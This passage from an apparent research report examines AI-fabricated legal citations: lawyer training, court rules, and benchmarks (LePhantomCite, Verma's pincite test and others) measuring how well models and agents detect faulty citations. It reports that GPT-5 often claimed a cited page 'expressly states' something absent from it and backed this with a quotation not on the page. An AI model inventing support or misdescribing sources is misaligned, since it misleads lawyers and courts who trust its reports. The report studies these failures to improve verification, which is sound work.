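| Advice on which tasks to give AI | Fewer open legal questions (Mehmood and colleagues) | Tested on judges |
| Practice with misquotations and misrepresented holdings | Similar errors in trained students' work (LSJ) | Proposed |
| A written record of each lookup | None | Proposed |

Training exercises should cover every type of citation error but spend most of the time on misquotations and misrepresented holdings. Lawyers can learn in minutes to look up an invented case, but comparing a claimed holding with the opinion takes practice. Checking that a source exists is not enough in other fields either. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes chemistry students who checked AI-generated references. Only 58% of the references they could verify as authentic were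 relevant to the essay topic.

An exercise could use several short briefs, some with one or two planted errors and some with none. After each brief, the lawyer would learn which errors they had missed and which sound citations they had wrongly flagged. The clean briefs matter because in Wolfe's visual search experiments, practice with frequent targets made people raise more false alarms. Clean briefs also prepare lawyers for real work, where most lookups find nothing wrong.

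The benefit may fade after the course ends. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments, with 11,759 people, on how long protection against misinformation lasts. As the title indicates, booster sessions that refresh people's memory can extend it. Nobody seems to have tested this for citation checking, but a firm could refresh its staff's memory by occasionally planting an error in a draft.

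Lawyers also need time to apply their training. Alimardani's experience suggests that checking every claim in a document against its source can take several hours. A firm that sets aside no time for this will probably get little from the training. A lawyer without that time could cite fewer cases or do the research without AI, which Alimardani points out may be faster for some tasks than using AI and verifying everything.

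The written record would list each citation with the database the lawyer searched, the case name that came up, the passage that supports the claim and the initials of the person who read it. Empty rows would show the partner which cases nobody had opened, so no one could assume a colleague had read them. Judge Wingate's rule that staff attach a printout of every cited case is a simple version of this. A lawyer in a hurry could fill in the rows without reading anything, so someone would have to spot-check them. The record might also encourage people to check just to fill it in, and only a trial could show whether it helps them catch more errors.

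### What courts and bar bodies require

Courts and bar bodies mostly require lawyers to verify citations but leave them to learn how on their own. The rules in California, Connecticut and Florida and the American Bar Association's opinion on AI do not appear to require practice at finding planted errors or a written record of lookups. Alimardani considers the AI guidance from the Supreme Court and the Law Society of New South Wales valuable but not enough to teach the necessary skills.

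Pakistan's Supreme Court has cautioned that judges who use JudgeGPT must verify its references. Mehmood and colleagues cite a 2025 United Nations report that also recommends training in AI literacy. Most federal judges in the American survey did not recall court administrators offering such training.

Alimardani suggests that compulsory training may be justified, and would have lawyers study cases in which others filed fabricated material. The value of such a requirement would depend on what the training had to cover. If the rule specified only a number of hours, lawyers could meet it by listening to a lecture about *Mata*, and such a lecture would do little more than warn them.

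A bar body could instead set a practical test in which lawyers check a short brief containing a few planted errors. To pass, they would have to find most of the errors without rejecting sound citations. Passing would show that a lawyer knows how to check citations, but not that they do it when facing a deadline, because test-takers expect to find errors.

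## Tests of software that checks citations

A program can look up every citation in a brief, including the ones a lawyer would skip before a deadline. If it did so reliably, far fewer invented cases would get past reviewers. Liu and colleagues built a test set, LePhantomCite, to measure how well language models check citations when they can search a legal database.

### What is in LePhantomCite

The researchers cut 245 federal appellate briefs into short passages, kept 1,000 that cited at least one case, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 descriptions of court holdings that language models had written for an earlier study, and checked each on Westlaw. Only 42 were right. The full set has 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty.

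The researchers created mismatched names by swapping in the name or reference of another real case, and wrong pincites by changing the page number to an earlier page of the same opinion. They created misquotations by having a model replace one or two words with synonyms, and they misrepresented content by altering the holding.

The non-existent citations are cruder than most fakes found in real documents. They combine random numbers with a reporter that doesn't exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", whereas the invented *Varghese* case had an ordinary reference. The difference probably matters little for software that looks up every citation, because a database lookup fails for both kinds, but a model without a database could spot the odd reporter.

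### How an agent checks a citation

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result before choosing the next. In the researchers' main set-up, the agent can look up a reference or search by keyword on CourtListener, open an opinion, search its text and search the web. It also keeps a list of the citations, quotations and holdings in the excerpt, and marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It has to stop after 30 steps.

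One excerpt quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and cited "130 S. Ct. at 608-09". GPT-5 looked up page 608 of that volume and found nothing, apparently because CourtListener lists a case under its first page. It then tried page 599, which brought up the case, and found both phrases in the opinion. That copy had no page numbers, so GPT-5 searched the web for the right page. It was still searching at step 28, and it ended with the pincite marked as pending. A person with Westlaw could probably have checked the page in a minute or two.

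### Which errors the agents found

Liu and colleagues ran the agents on 390 of the excerpts. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model and access to CourtListener and the web.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 41.1% |
| Share of flags that were right (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% | 12.0% |
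| Non-existent citations found | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Mismatched names found | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 49.1% |
| Wrong pincites found | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Misquotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented content found | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

GPT-5 caught the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. About three in four of Claude Code's flags were right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. A lawyer checking their own brief can tolerate GPT-5's false alarms, since each one takes only a lookup to rule out, but there would be too many for a court that sent out a warning for every flag.

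All six agents except Qwen3-8B, a small model, found more than 80% of the non-existent citations and mismatched names. But these results rest on few examples. Judging by the percentages, the 390 excerpts contained only 31 non-existent citations. An agent that normally missed 9% of such citations would still find all 31 about one time in 20.

Being able to search made a large difference. Without it, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors.

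More than a third of GPT-5's misses happened because it reached the 30-step limit before checking the citation. It repeated lookups in 40% of the excerpts, which used up some of those steps. Another 31% of its misses had causes such as stopping before it had checked every citation. An agent working through a whole brief could do worse, because the excerpts typically contained two case citations and the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. An ordinary program that extracts every citation and looks it up once would avoid repeated lookups and skipped citations. The agent could then check only the citations that the lookup didn't settle.

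GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models have since replaced both it and Opus 4.8. The newer models would probably score higher, especially with more steps. But a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and a better model couldn't read what was missing from them.

### Real cases that the database lacks

The 390 excerpts included 132 real citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources and left 33 undecided. Liu and colleagues conclude that weaker models treat a failed lookup as evidence of fabrication, while stronger ones check elsewhere before deciding.

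About a tenth of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener. At that rate, Gemini would raise false alarms about missing cases for roughly 6.6% of all citations, GPT-5 for 2.5% and Claude Code for 1.1%, not counting other kinds of false alarm.

When Claude Code could not find an opinion by its Westlaw number, it tried to find it by its content. This can confirm that the case exists but not that the number belongs to it, so it would not expose a mismatch like the one in *Tinch*.

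The test probably makes this problem look easier than it is. The researchers planted errors only in citations that CourtListener could find, so an agent that assumed every Westlaw number missing from CourtListener was real would always have been right. Since invented cases can have Westlaw numbers too, the results don't show whether an agent can tell a made-up number from a real one.

GPT-5's way of confirming missing cases also has a weakness. It accepted *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, after a web search found a federal court document that cited it. That was reasonable for a case from 2006, but a recent fabrication can appear in genuine court documents, as *Varghese* did.

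A complete free database would solve much of this, but only if software could use it. Liu and colleagues note that Canada's CanLII did not allow automated agents when they wrote.

### Why most flags can be wrong

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are faulty. The share in real filings is probably far lower, so a citation that a model flags there is less likely to be faulty. The test's precision figures can't be used to calculate how much less likely, because they count the stretches of text that a model marked rather than citations, and one citation can have several, such as the reference, a quotation and a holding.

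Suppose a program catches 85% of faulty citations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The table shows the result for 2,000 citations, or 100 briefs with 20 citations each.

| Share of citations that are faulty | Faulty citations caught | Sound citations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 425 of 500 | 75 | 85% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1's fabrication rate) | 112 of 131 | 93 | 54% |
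| 1% | 17 of 20 | 99 | 15% |
| 0.1% | about 2 of 2 | 100 | 2% |

The program performs equally well in every row, but its flags become less trustworthy because there are fewer faulty citations to catch and more sound ones to flag by mistake. When one citation in a hundred is faulty, the program would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.9% of sound citations for half its flags to be right.

Even a program whose flags are right only 15% of the time can save a lot of work. At three minutes each, looking up all 2,000 citations takes 100 hours, while looking up the 116 flagged ones takes less than six. A reviewer who looks up every flagged citation and recognises 98% of the faulty ones among them catches about 17 of the 20 faulty citations in the full set. A reviewer who recognises faults equally well but looks up 60% of the citations without software catches about 12.

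But a reviewer who finds that six out of seven flags are wrong may start to dismiss them. If they dismissed 30% of the flags without checking them, they would catch only about 12 faulty citations, no more than without the software.

Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen documents automatically at or before filing. If courts do this, a clerk should look up each flagged citation before the court accuses anyone, because a pro se litigant without Westlaw would find it hard to prove that an obscure case is real.

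### Does the source support the claim?

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models can tell when a real case doesn't support the point a lawyer cites it for. Verma gave each of 14 model set-ups a passage with one citation marked and the text of the cited page, or of the whole document if the citation gave no page. The model had to say whether the source supported the passage. Verma created faulty citations by substituting another case or changing only the page number.

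The models caught 93% to 100% of citations that pointed to a case from an unrelated document. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They also flagged 4% to 52% of sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest false alarms but also caught the fewest wrong pages in court opinions. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 82% of wrong pages in briefs and flagged 14.4% of sound citations, or about three in a brief with 20 sound citations.

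Better databases would help models check pincites, but probably wouldn't be enough. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's poor results to missing page numbers in free databases, not to any limit on the model's ability. But when Verma gave models the text of the cited page, they still missed many pincites to the wrong page.

For about two thirds of the wrong-page citations it accepted, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. One passage quoted a rule about analysing statements in context, but the page it cited was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a quotation that does not appear on the page. A lawyer who read only GPT-5's explanation would have little reason to doubt the citation.

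Verma then instructed the models to check quotations word for word and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. They caught more wrong pages but also flagged more sound citations. In court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78% of wrong pages, up from 59%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 52%, up from 37%, and its false-alarm rate rose by only one percentage point.

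Software may not need a language model to check quotations. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage that contained a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page, and a plain text search would have shown that they were missing.

Some citations labelled as errors in this test may be valid, because a changed page number can point to a page that happens to support the claim. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs.

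Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, got much better results by giving models the entire opinion. They used a model to generate 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The opinions supported a quarter of the claims, contradicted half and lacked the information needed to judge the rest. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the seven models they tested, classified 97% of the claims correctly. It may have had an advantage because the researchers had also used it to extract the real examples on which they modelled the claims.

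Across the seven models, 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted passed as supported, compared with 15.4% of those it didn't address. The models most often missed the error when a claim mentioned a precedent that the opinion never cited. Some of the labels seem too strict, though. One claim labelled "unsupported" described a conviction as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gave only the statute's number, but the statute covers that offence.

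The models wrongly rejected 2.2% of the supported claims, far below most of the false-alarm rates in Verma's test. But a model had written those claims directly from the opinions, and lawyers cite more loosely, so Verma's rates are probably a better guide to real briefs.

### Checking from memory

A chatbot that can't search can only check a brief's citations from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models this way. In one task, each model read a paragraph containing one citation, reported whether the citation had an error, such as a wrong volume or page number, and corrected any error it found.

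The models scored between 41 and 76 out of 100, but wrong answers earn partial credit, so these scores are not detection rates. A fully correct answer is worth five points, a false alarm two and a missed error one. If half of the paragraphs were sound, a program that approved every citation would score 60. Only one of the 21 models, SaulLM-54B, scored higher than that. It had extra training on legal text.

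In another task, the models had to say whether a named case was the right authority for a legal principle, and they scored between 67 and 96. This task may have been too easy. In the example Chen and colleagues publish, the question names the correct case just before asking about a different one, so a model could answer by comparing the two names.

If the AI programs that the lawyer in *Noland* relied on had no access to a case-law database, their output was weak evidence of whether his citations were real.

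### What is left for people to do

Liu and colleagues did not test lawyers on their excerpts, so LePhantomCite has no human baseline. A careful lawyer with the same tools and time might score higher or lower than GPT-5's 84.4%.

If software looked up every citation, people would mainly have to decide whether its flags are right and read the cited opinions to check that the document represents them accurately. A reviewer can usually resolve a flag about a missing case by searching a second database. A flag about a holding takes legal judgement, and a reviewer can wrongly accept or reject it. Law students who reviewed debt claims, for example, sometimes overruled correct advice.

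On the multiple-choice questions about holdings, Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a second, much cheaper model agreed. The share of questions answered with a wrong holding fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share sent to a person even though the correct holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is a good trade if a wrong citation does much more harm than an unnecessary lookup, as it usually does in court.

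Adding more models helps only to a limited extent, because they tend to get the same claims wrong. In the test by Demir and Canbaz, for each of 290 claims, at least three of the seven models got it wrong. Based on the models' error rates, there would have been only about 50 such claims if their mistakes had been unrelated. The researchers are more optimistic about combining models, since all seven were wrong on only eight claims. But when the models disagree, someone still has to find out which are right.

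For most briefs, it would be sensible for software to look up every case and search for every quotation, and for a lawyer to read the opinions the argument depends on. The lawyer should read those opinions even if the software flags nothing.

### Trusting a clean report

Someone who receives a report with no flags may stop checking, a form of automation bias that clinicians also showed with the prescribing software.

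A brief can contain faulty citations even when the software flags none. One program catches 85% of faulty citations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 6.57% of citations are faulty and errors occur independently, about 20% of the 20-citation briefs in which it flags nothing would contain at least one faulty citation. If 1% are faulty, the figure is about 3%.

Software misses some kinds of errors so often that a clean report is almost no evidence that they are absent. Claude Code found 3.6% of the wrong pincites in LePhantomCite, so a lawyer who relied on it to check pincites would miss nearly all the wrong ones. A lawyer could also miss misrepresented holdings by assuming that the software checks them when it checks only whether cases exist.

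The report could reduce this risk by listing, for each citation, whether the program confirmed the case, the name, the quotation, the page and the holding. It should mark anything the program could not check as unchecked. GPT-5's list of pending items already works somewhat like this. For holdings, the report should show the passage from the opinion instead of the model's explanation, because Verma found that those explanations often describe text that isn't there. The program can also search for the passage in the opinion before displaying it, as the software in the Los Angeles debt study did.

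None of these tests measured how people respond to a clean report from the software. Researchers could give two groups of lawyers the same brief, containing one misrepresented holding that the software is known to miss, and show the clean report to only one group. If 50% of the lawyers without the report caught the error and only 30% of those with it did, the report would have made lawyers worse at catching errors that the software misses.
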